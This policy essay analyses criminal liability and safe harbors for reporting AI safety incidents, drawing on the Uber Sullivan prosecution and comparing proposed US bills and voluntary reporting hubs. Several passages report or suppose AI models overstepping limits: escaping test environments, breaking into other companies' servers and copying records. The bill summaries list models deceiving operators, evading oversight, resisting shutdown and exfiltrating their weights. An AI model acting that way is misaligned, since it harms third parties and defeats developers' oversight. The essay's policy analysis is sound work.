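Joseph Sullivan became chief security officer of the ride-hailing company Uber in 2015. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was already investigating a 2014 data breach at Uber, and Sullivan testified to the agency about the company's security. In October 2016, hackers broke into Uber's systems in much the same way as in 2014. They took the names and license numbers of about 600,000 people. They also took the personal details of 57 million customers, according to *Appellate court upholds sentence for former Uber cyber executive Joe Sullivan* (Dissent, 2025).

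Sullivan knew that the breach contradicted what Uber had told the FTC about encrypting its data. McKeown (2025), writing for the Ninth Circuit in *USA v. Sullivan*, recounts that Sullivan and his team paid the hackers $100,000 to delete the data and sign an agreement that described the theft as security research. Sullivan did not tell Uber's general counsel, and he approved new statements to the FTC that the data were encrypted. When a new chief executive arrived in 2017, Sullivan told him about the hack but falsely said that the hackers had not downloaded any data. The chief executive discovered the truth, fired Sullivan and announced the breach.

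In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstructing the FTC's investigation and of misprision of a felony, the crime of concealing a felony someone else committed. A judge sentenced him to three years of probation. The Ninth Circuit upheld both convictions in March 2025 and refused to rehear the case that November. Sullivan then asked the Supreme Court to hear it, arguing that courts in other parts of the country would have required the jury to find a closer link between his conduct and the investigation, according to MLex's *Former Uber security chief pushes for US Supreme Court review of conviction* (2026). The Justice Department opposed the request, and the Supreme Court denied it on June 29, 2026, according to its *Order List* (2026).

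The consequences of prompt disclosure are hard to estimate. When the FTC finally learned of the breach, it withdrew its proposed settlement with Uber and prepared one with additional reporting obligations, which were mild compared with what followed. Uber would probably have been better off if Sullivan had told the FTC, but he had a personal reason to stay silent, because he was responsible for Uber's security and had just vouched for it under oath.

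Sullivan argued that he had no personal legal duty to tell the FTC anything. The Ninth Circuit did not decide this question, because Uber conceded that it had such a duty, and a person who willfully causes a company to break its duty is also guilty. The ruling matters to safety chiefs at AI companies, many of which are based in California. The states' AI reporting laws carry only civil penalties, but an executive who hides an incident from a federal agency that is already investigating the company could face up to five years in prison for obstruction.

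Misprision would be harder to apply to an escaped AI model, because prosecutors must prove that somebody committed a felony. In the Uber case, the hackers had violated the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act. If a model breaks into another firm's server without any person intending it, there may be no felony to conceal. The Ninth Circuit held that the hackers' agreement with Uber could not authorize their access after the fact. By the same logic, a developer that intentionally broke into a system could not undo the crime by persuading the victim to forgive it.

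### Whether prosecutions make others report

Executives who report on time aren't prosecuted under these laws, so the cases are a poor guide to how many people the laws persuade to report. Loh, Chu and Sullivan all stayed silent and were caught. Some people in the same position may have reported because they feared prison, and others may have stayed silent without being caught.

The Sullivan case got the attention of security professionals, and two industry groups, the Cloud Security Alliance and the Security Innovation Network, joined the appeal as friends of the court. This attention doesn't show whether security officers now disclose more or have become more guarded. A count of breach announcements would be hard to interpret, because any increase could come from a new disclosure rule instead of the conviction. In December 2023, seven months after Sullivan was sentenced, the Securities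 and Exchange Commission began requiring listed companies to disclose serious cyberattacks within four business days of deciding that they are material.

The evidence on what lawyers told companies after the product-safety cases is slightly better. Retail Consumer Products Law advised manufacturers and importers to decide who tracks incidents, train staff to pass on complaints, and document everything accurately. A chilling effect would produce the opposite advice. But law firms publish such advice to advertise, and they may be more cautious in private with a client who has already missed a reporting deadline.

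A useful study would compare reports to the CPSC before and after the 2019 indictment and the 2023 convictions, and measure how long companies took to report after the first injury. A shorter delay would be better evidence that the prosecutions encouraged reporting than a larger number of reports, which might only mean that more products were dangerous.

### Trivial reports, deliberate ignorance and unclear deadlines

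People who face prison for reporting too little, but no penalty for reporting too much, may report every minor malfunction to regulators. The spill rule limits over-reporting by covering only harmful quantities, which for oil generally means enough to leave a visible sheen on the water. No equally simple test exists for an AI model's behavior. The product-safety law instead punishes only knowing and willful failures to report, so an executive who honestly misjudges a borderline case has not committed a crime.

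Over-reporting would also be less of a burden in AI than in most industries. If ten frontier developers each sent two reports a week, a regulator would receive about 1,000 a year, whereas NASA handles more than that every week from people in aviation. Vague reports would be a bigger problem. A lawyer who wants to protect an executive from a charge of failing to report can file a report that mentions an incident without explaining it, just as Gree's first report mentioned fires but not their cause.

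The more serious objection is that executives could deliberately avoid learning about incidents, because they cannot willfully withhold what they do not know. At the September 2012 meeting, the Gree manager urged Gree USA not to have another company test the dehumidifiers, since the test would show that the plastic failed to meet fire-safety standards. If someone strongly suspects a fact and deliberately avoids confirming it, American courts generally treat them as if they knew it. That rule could apply to an AI executive who cancels a test because of what it would show. It would not apply to one who never pays for monitoring, so a reporting crime needs a separate duty to test models and keep logs.

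It can also be hard to say when the duty to report begins. Gree's companies accepted that they had enough information by September 19, 2012, after two months of fires, tests and emails. The CPSC's rules normally give a company ten working days to investigate and another 24 hours to report. If that period had started with the video, Gree's deadline would have been around August 10. Prosecutors avoided a dispute over the start date by choosing one when nobody could seriously deny knowing about the danger. Choosing a late date protects executives from conviction in doubtful cases, but it also lets them delay reporting for several weeks at little risk.

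The effect of a reporting law also depends on whose knowledge triggers the duty to report. If OpenAI's leaders knew as little before the Hugging Face attack as the company says, a law that punished executives for willful silence would not have produced an earlier warning, even though some employees had seen the signs. A law could instead start the company's duty when any employee has good reason to suspect an incident, as EPA's Audit Policy does, and reserve prison for executives who learn of the incident and conceal it.

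## Safe harbors proposed for AI incident reports

Several bills in Congress would require frontier developers to report safety incidents to the federal government. One of them, the *AI Incident Reporting Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026), would also stop prosecutors from using a report against the company that filed it, though apparently not against the executive who approved it. Other proposals would keep reports confidential, or give companies some protection from lawsuits if they submit to audits or publish safety documents. Most of these proposals would do little to protect executives from prison.

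### The FRONTIER Act

The July 2026 text of the *FRONTIER Act* (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026) would have the Commerce Department open a confidential channel where developers and the public could report critical safety incidents. The bill defines these more broadly than the state laws do. A developer would have to report losing control of a frontier model or having model weights stolen, even if nobody was hurt.

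The deadlines would be the same as in Illinois. A company would have 72 hours to report an incident once it reasonably believed one had occurred, and 24 hours to alert the police to an imminent risk of death or serious injury. A late report could cost the company up to $1 million a day.

The reports would have limited confidentiality. Commerce would have to restrict access to staff with a specific need, but state attorneys general could opt in to receive the same reports, and those who did could sue developers for breaking the reporting rules. They could not use the Act to punish the incident itself, but generally applicable state laws would still apply, according to the summary from the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan. An attorney general could therefore read a confidential report of a break-in and open an investigation under consumer-protection law, much as Alabama did after OpenAI's public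 announcement. Neither the reporting section nor the summary contains a bar on using reports as evidence.

The bill grew out of a June draft that, according to the Future of Privacy Forum, included protections for whistleblowing employees. The July text dropped them and cut the reporting deadline from 15 days to 72 hours, according to *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong. An engineer could still use the public channel, but nothing in the reporting section would stop the company from firing them for it. This was a poor trade because a shorter deadline helps only if the company decides to report, whereas protecting engineers makes it riskier for the company to stay silent.

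The July text would also have overridden state rules on incident reporting, because its sponsors wanted a "uniform national standard" (*Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, 2026). Trahan has since revised the bill, and her version leaves stronger state laws in place, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). Representative Jay Obernolte, who led the original with her, has not formally joined the revised version.

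Keeping the state laws preserves California's and Illinois's protections for employees, but a developer may then have to report the same incident to several governments. Even if Congress promised not to use a report against an executive, a state prosecutor might have a copy the company filed under state law.

### The AI Incident Reporting Act

Representative Nathaniel Moran introduced this bill on June 25, 2026, according to PYMNTS's *House Bill Would Require Frontier AI Developers to Report Dangerous Activity* (2026). Commerce would decide which developers it covers, based mainly on what their models can do. They would have seven days to send a detailed description of any of the following:

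- a model trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, resist shutdown or get into systems without authorization;
- the theft of model weights, a credible attempt to steal them, or a model's own attempt to copy them out;
- a capability that could seriously help with cyberattacks or with building weapons such as biological or nuclear ones;
- a model's unprompted ability to speed up AI research, if the developer believes this could have serious implications for security or public safety;
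- a near miss that would have posed a serious risk and that only luck prevented.

The near-miss clause would cover a model that failed to sabotage a power company only because the target server was offline, but not one that the developer's own firewall stopped, although other developers might learn just as much from that case. There is also an exception for bad behavior that arises only in a test designed to elicit it, provided that the model is not in production use and the behavior doesn't suggest it would act similarly in production.

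Moran's bill exempts incident reports from public-records laws, and filing one does not waive attorney-client privilege or trade-secret protection. Nobody may use the report, or material created solely to prepare it, in a civil, criminal or administrative case against the developer that submitted it. Federal, state and local governments may not use the information to regulate the developer or take enforcement action against it.

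These protections have three limits. Officials may use the information to respond to a risk to national security or public safety, and to enforce the reporting rules. Anyone can also still be held liable for the underlying incident through evidence obtained independently of the report. The protection therefore amounts to use immunity for the company, which looks stronger than what the spill rule now gives individuals.

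The clause does not mention officers or employees. The bill defines a developer as "any person or entity" that develops or trains a covered model, so a defense lawyer could argue that an executive qualifies. But the clause protects the developer "that submitted the report", which would normally be the company. Commerce could send the report to the FBI, which would have to follow the same restrictions, but these cover only the report's use against the developer.

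Congress's 2022 law on reporting cyberattacks against critical infrastructure is broader. It keeps a company's report out of evidence in any court or regulatory proceeding, without specifying who the defendant must be. Moran's bill uses similar wording but limits the protection to cases against the developer. A few more words would extend it to executives. Their omission may be an oversight, or the drafters may have wanted to keep executives accountable, as the Justice Department does when it offers leniency to companies but not to their managers.

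### The SAFE AI Act and the MONITOR Act

In November 2026, Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer released an outline of the SAFE AI Act, which would make incident reporting mandatory. According to their announcement, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), the bill would include civil penalties and let states adopt stronger rules. The announcement does not mention any protection for companies or employees who report incidents.

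The bill's main effect on disclosure may come from other provisions. Hashim and colleagues report that, under the discussion draft that followed, government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies used or released them. Their presence would make a hidden incident more likely to be discovered. In the worked example, that can be enough to make even an unprotected executive disclose. But most of the bill's measures would not apply for 18 months.

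The draft would also make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against third parties. This would benefit victims, but a company that reported an incident its victim did not suspect would expose itself to a lawsuit.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on December 3, according to Targeted News Service, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. The comparison by Hashim and colleagues covers its licensing system but not incident reporting. Licensing makes disclosure riskier for developers, because an official who learns that a model broke into another company may refuse to approve it. It would also be hard to reconcile with Moran's ban on using reports to regulate the company that files them. Officials could probably rely on his exception for risks to public safety, but if that exception covers licensing decisions, the ban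 would protect developers much less.

### Voluntary reporting hubs

In 2024 the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington think tank, published *Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues), which proposes a voluntary national reporting hub. The hub would accept reports from companies, researchers, civil society groups and the public. It would cover hazards as well as actual harm, so a company could report a dangerous capability before anybody used it. Croxton and colleagues estimate that the hub would cost $10 million to $25 million a year.

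The proposed hub would be housed at the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), a federal agency that sets technical standards and doesn't punish companies. NASA collects pilots' reports for the same reason. People filing reports could choose to reveal their identity only to the hub's staff, and companies that shared their reports with other contributors would get earlier or fuller access to the data.

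Croxton and colleagues leave out the waiver of penalties that pilots can claim by showing NASA's receipt for their incident report. They offer no immunity, and suggest that staff might share incidents with the Justice Department while taking steps to "minimize retribution" against organizations that came forward. Executives worried about prosecution would want to know what those steps were. The proposal gives employees more protection, since it would bar companies from retaliating against those who report credible threats.

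*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* (Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers share safety-critical information with government, industry and civil society, with different recipients getting different details. This would help with the fear of losing trade secrets, because a rival might learn that models can escape through a certain kind of software flaw without learning whose model did so or how the company trained it. It would help less with the fear of prison, because prosecutors could subpoena the fuller version given to the government.

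### Audits and publication in exchange for protection from lawsuits

In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025), Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House later that year, proposes a different exchange. Developers could choose to be certified by private bodies that the government licenses and oversees. If customers misused their models, certified developers would be protected from tort suits, in which victims seek compensation.

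Ball's proposal could reveal information about incidents if certifiers demanded it and had access to the company's logs. Developers would then have a continuing reason to be candid, because a certifier could threaten to withdraw a valuable certification. But certifiers that depend on developers for business might hesitate to make that threat. The protection also would not apply to the intrusions of 2026, because they happened when the developers' own tests went wrong, not through customer misuse.

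The Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise (RISE) Act, which Senator Cynthia Lummis introduced in June 2025, is narrower. It would protect developers from civil suits over errors that occur when professionals such as doctors and lawyers use their products to serve clients. In return, developers would have to publish documents describing the model and its intended behavior, and update them within 30 days of finding a significant new way that it fails. The protection would not cover recklessness or willful misconduct.

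The 30-day rule is useful for incident reporting because a company that hides a failure risks losing its protection from lawsuits. But that protection covers only claims by clients of professionals who use the model, so a payroll company whose server the model had broken into could still sue. Neither Ball's proposal nor the RISE Act would affect criminal charges.

### Protection for outside researchers

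Some proposals called safe harbors protect people who test other companies' models. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) ask developers to promise not to sue researchers who look for flaws in good faith or suspend their accounts. A memo from the Federation of American Scientists proposes that Congress create a safe harbor for research on generative AI platforms and rewards for people who find safety flaws.

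These protections would not shield an executive whose own company caused an incident. They could still affect the executive's decision about whether to disclose it, because researchers who don't fear lawsuits are more likely to find evidence of incidents that a company has hidden. Outside researchers found the posts on a German website that appeared to come from OpenAI's agents.

### Who is left exposed

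Three of the designs contain enough detail about reporting to compare clause by clause.

| | FRONTIER Act (July 2026 text) | AI Incident Reporting Act | Federation of American Scientists' hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who reports | Developers must; the public may | Developers must | Companies, researchers and the public may |
| Deadline | 72 hours | 7 days | None |
| Who receives reports | Commerce, and state attorneys general who opt in | Commerce, which may share them with other agencies | Probably NIST, which may share them with other agencies |
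| Confidentiality | Only staff who need access | Exempt from public-records laws | Reporter can stay anonymous outside the hub |
| Use as evidence against the company | Allowed | Barred, with exceptions | Allowed |
| Use as evidence against an executive | Allowed | Apparently allowed | Allowed |
| Protection for employees who report | None | None | Bans retaliation |

All three would leave an executive open to prosecution after reporting. So would Ball's proposal and the RISE Act, which concern only civil suits. Moran's bill comes closest to protecting executives, but it may also increase their risk, because prosecutors who have trouble using a report against the company might concentrate on the people named in it.

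### One break-in under three designs

Suppose an engineer finds on Monday that a model in a hacking test was inside a payroll company's server all weekend and copied the records of 300 workers. The payroll company has not noticed. The executive in charge had approved the test with reduced safeguards.

Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, the developer would probably have to report a loss of control by 9 a.m. on Thursday, although the bill's definitions do not explain the term. The report could be short, but it would have to give the date, the reason the event qualified, whether it involved internal use of the model, and anything else Commerce required by regulation. Commerce would have to review the report, and an attorney general who had opted in would also get a copy and could ask who approved the test. If the executive had signed the report, a prosecutor could quote it as her own statement.

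Under Moran's bill, the developer would have until the following Monday to report the incident. The exception for test behavior probably would not apply, because the test was supposed to elicit hacking of practice machines, not of a real business. The report would have to describe any known safeguard failure, and that description might well point to the executive's decision. Prosecutors could not use the report against the company, but they could apparently use it to question the executive and perhaps to charge her.

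As in a hospital, the protection under Moran's bill would start too late. It would not cover an engineer's first message to a manager, because the engineer did not write it solely to prepare a report. It also would not cover server logs or an internal inquiry whose main purpose was to fix the problem.

With the voluntary hub, the developer would not have to report the incident. If it did, only the hub's staff would need to know its name, and it might learn from other companies' reports. But staff could tell the Justice Department, and the executive would have no receipt to show a prosecutor. A company that fears a lawsuit more than another escape would probably not file.

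None of these three designs explicitly requires anyone to tell the payroll company about the theft. State data-breach laws generally require businesses to notify people whose records they hold, but the company can't do that if it doesn't know about the theft. Officials could warn the company, and Moran's bill lets them use reports to reduce risks to public safety, but they might not consider 300 payroll records a public-safety matter.

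The two bills would give the company and the executive different incentives. If the break-in surfaced after 180 days, the maximum penalty for failing to report it would be about $177 million under the FRONTIER Act and $346 million under Moran's bill. With a 30% chance of discovery, the company's expected penalty for hiding it would be up to $53 million under the FRONTIER Act and $104 million under Moran's bill. Actual penalties could be lower, and Moran's bill would require Commerce to consider how culpable the company was, but most boards would still want to report the break-in.

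The executive would not pay those penalties. If she were in a position like the unprotected executive's in the worked example, she would be better off hiding the break-in, unless the bar on using reports covered her and she trusted it. Under the bills, a company that knows about the incident would therefore report it, but the executive might still not tell the board.

### Reporting to escape punishment for recklessness

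Critics of any safe harbor can object that it might protect a reckless developer, such as one that knows its test environment has leaked twice, runs the next test anyway to save a week, and then files a prompt report when a model escapes. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, reporting would only spare that developer a fine for not reporting. Moran's bill protects a report about a reckless act as fully as one about an accident.

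Prosecutors could still bring a case on independent evidence, but they might struggle to prove that the evidence was independent. In 1990, a federal appeals court set aside the convictions of Oliver North, a White House aide in the Iran-Contra affair, because his immunized testimony to Congress might have influenced the witnesses at his trial. It isn't clear whether courts would read Moran's bill as strictly, but a company could try to get the same protection by putting every damaging fact in its report.

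A safe harbor could exclude recklessness, as the RISE Act does. That exclusion works for protection from fines or lawsuits but works badly for protection from prosecution, because the most plausible hacking charge against an AI executive requires recklessness. An executive worried about that charge would lose protection if the exclusion applied, and her lawyer could not tell her in advance whether a court would apply it.

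There is less need to exclude reckless developers from a bar on using the report as evidence, because prosecutors could still use logs, emails and witnesses that they find in other ways. Legislators could extend this protection to everyone who reports honestly, including executives, and reserve any reduction in penalties for developers that were not reckless. They could also let prosecutors follow leads from the report, which would make it easier to convict reckless executives but would make the protection less attractive. The dispute over the spill rule was partly about whether to allow prosecutors to follow such leads.

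A safe harbor needs an explicit condition that reports be honest. Moran's bill bars the use of a report in "any civil or criminal action" against the developer, except to enforce the bill's own rules, which carry only civil penalties. Read literally, this could stop prosecutors from charging a company with lying to the government in the report. The spill rule avoids that problem by allowing prosecutions for perjury and false statements.

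Deadlines can stop a company from waiting to see whether anyone notices an incident. But if missing the deadline ended the protection, companies would face the same problem as in the Gree case, where a complete report after several months would have been evidence of a crime. Moran's bill does not make its protection depend on meeting the deadline. A company that reported late would owe penalties for the delay, but the bar on using its report would apparently remain, so it would still have some reason to report.

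Companies should also have to fix what went wrong to qualify for protection. Moran's bill requires developers to update Commerce on the steps they are taking to reduce the risk, but does not make those steps a condition of protection. EPA's audit discount depends on correcting the violation and preventing another. An AI safe harbor could require a developer to suspend similar tests until it had closed the route by which the model escaped. Such a rule might have stopped OpenAI from resuming its hacking tests days before its agents broke into Hugging Face. A limit on repeat claims, like those in the audit policy and NASA's system, would keep a developer from claiming protection each time a model escaped its test environment.

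### Flooding the regulator

Protection can also encourage companies to report too much. Moran's bill would make information in a report harder for the government to use against the developer, so a cautious lawyer would include as much as possible. The capability clauses would add more reports. If ten developers each released one model a month, and every model could materially help with serious cyberattacks, Commerce would get 120 capability reports a year in addition to any incident reports.

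A competent office could handle that number, but it would have more trouble finding the few sentences that matter in a 200-page filing. For reports about an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm, the Secretary would also have to inform ten congressional leaders and committee chairs within 48 hours. This helps Congress oversee the department, but it gives companies more reason to worry about leaks, and therefore to write vague reports that would do them less harm if leaked.

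Better definitions of a reportable incident would help, but they may take years to settle. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) notes that cyber incident reporting still lacked a settled definition four years after Congress passed the 2022 law requiring it. Moran's bill gives Commerce 180 days to write its guidelines and requires it to minimize ambiguity and duplication. The bill also lets developers report before they have all the facts and add more later, which reduces the pressure to include everything in the first report.

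To handle the volume of reports, the July text of the FRONTIER Act would require Commerce to review every report from a developer but let it choose which reports from the public to read. That is reasonable for the thousands of reports people might send about a chatbot's odd answers, but an anonymous engineer's warning could go unread among them. The channel would need a way for employees to show that they work at the company without revealing their names to their employer.

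Legislators could also limit the bar on using reports as evidence to facts the government did not already have. They could require each report to include a one-page summary of what happened, who was harmed and what the developer has done about it, so that developers could not comply by mentioning a break-in only deep in a long report.

### Hiding facts behind privilege

Moran's bill would cover only material created for the "sole purpose" of preparing or submitting an incident report. This limits protection for embarrassing documents that a developer might try to label as preparation for a report. For example, an engineer's notes would not become secret just because a lawyer later attached them to one.

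But the same test could distort internal investigations. A company might run two inquiries, one by lawyers to prepare the report and another by engineers to fix the test environment. The lawyers would have good reason to keep the engineers' inquiry short, because prosecutors could obtain its findings. Protecting the engineers' analysis as well would encourage a fuller investigation but hide more from victims and courts. Logs and other raw records should stay available in either case, and a duty to preserve them would be more useful than a longer report.

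Outside auditors could also catch omissions by comparing a company's incident reports with its logs. Under the July text of the FRONTIER Act, a large developer would have to hire an independent auditor each year and provide the records, staff and systems the auditor needed. The largest developers would also need continuing assessments by a licensed verification organization. However, developers could restrict an auditor's note-taking and copying for security reasons, and a yearly audit might come too late to help the payroll company.

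Employees can correct a misleading report sooner, so the lack of whistleblower protections matters. The engineer who found the break-in knows whether the report mentions the reduced safeguards. Croxton and colleagues suggest copying the protections in SB 1047, a California AI safety bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. The bill would have barred employers from preventing or punishing such disclosures by employees. A federal version would also need to protect an engineer who took part in the test, because the company could otherwise threaten to blame that engineer for the break-in.

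### Leaving victims without compensation

Moran's bill would keep a report out of any lawsuit the payroll company brought against the developer. The company could sue using its own server logs, but only if it learned of the break-in and still had the logs. Confidential reporting can therefore leave a victim worse off than a public announcement would, even though the government knows about the break-in.

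Proposals that protect developers from lawsuits in exchange for audits harm victims more directly, because part of the benefit to developers is money that victims would otherwise have collected. Ball's supporters can reply that better safety practices would mean fewer victims, and that the customer who misused the model would still be liable. That reply is fair when the customer is a large company, but it offers little to somebody injured by an anonymous criminal with no assets. Requiring certified developers to carry insurance or pay into a compensation fund would answer the objection better.

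In October, Trahan proposed the CLAIM Act, which would help third parties sue AI developers (Wu, 2026, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal*). Such a law, combined with a narrow bar on using incident reports as evidence in criminal cases, could preserve compensation while reducing executives' fear of prison. But a company would hesitate to write a detailed report if plaintiffs could use it in civil suits.

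The simplest remedy is to make protection depend on telling the victim. The developer in the example might have to warn the payroll company within three days, help it find out what the model took, and preserve the logs for any lawsuit. The developer could still keep its analysis of the failure confidential.

This would make disclosure more expensive for the developer, because the payroll company could then sue. A limit on damages like the one for cooperating cartel members would let the payroll company recover its losses and give the developer less reason to hide the break-in.
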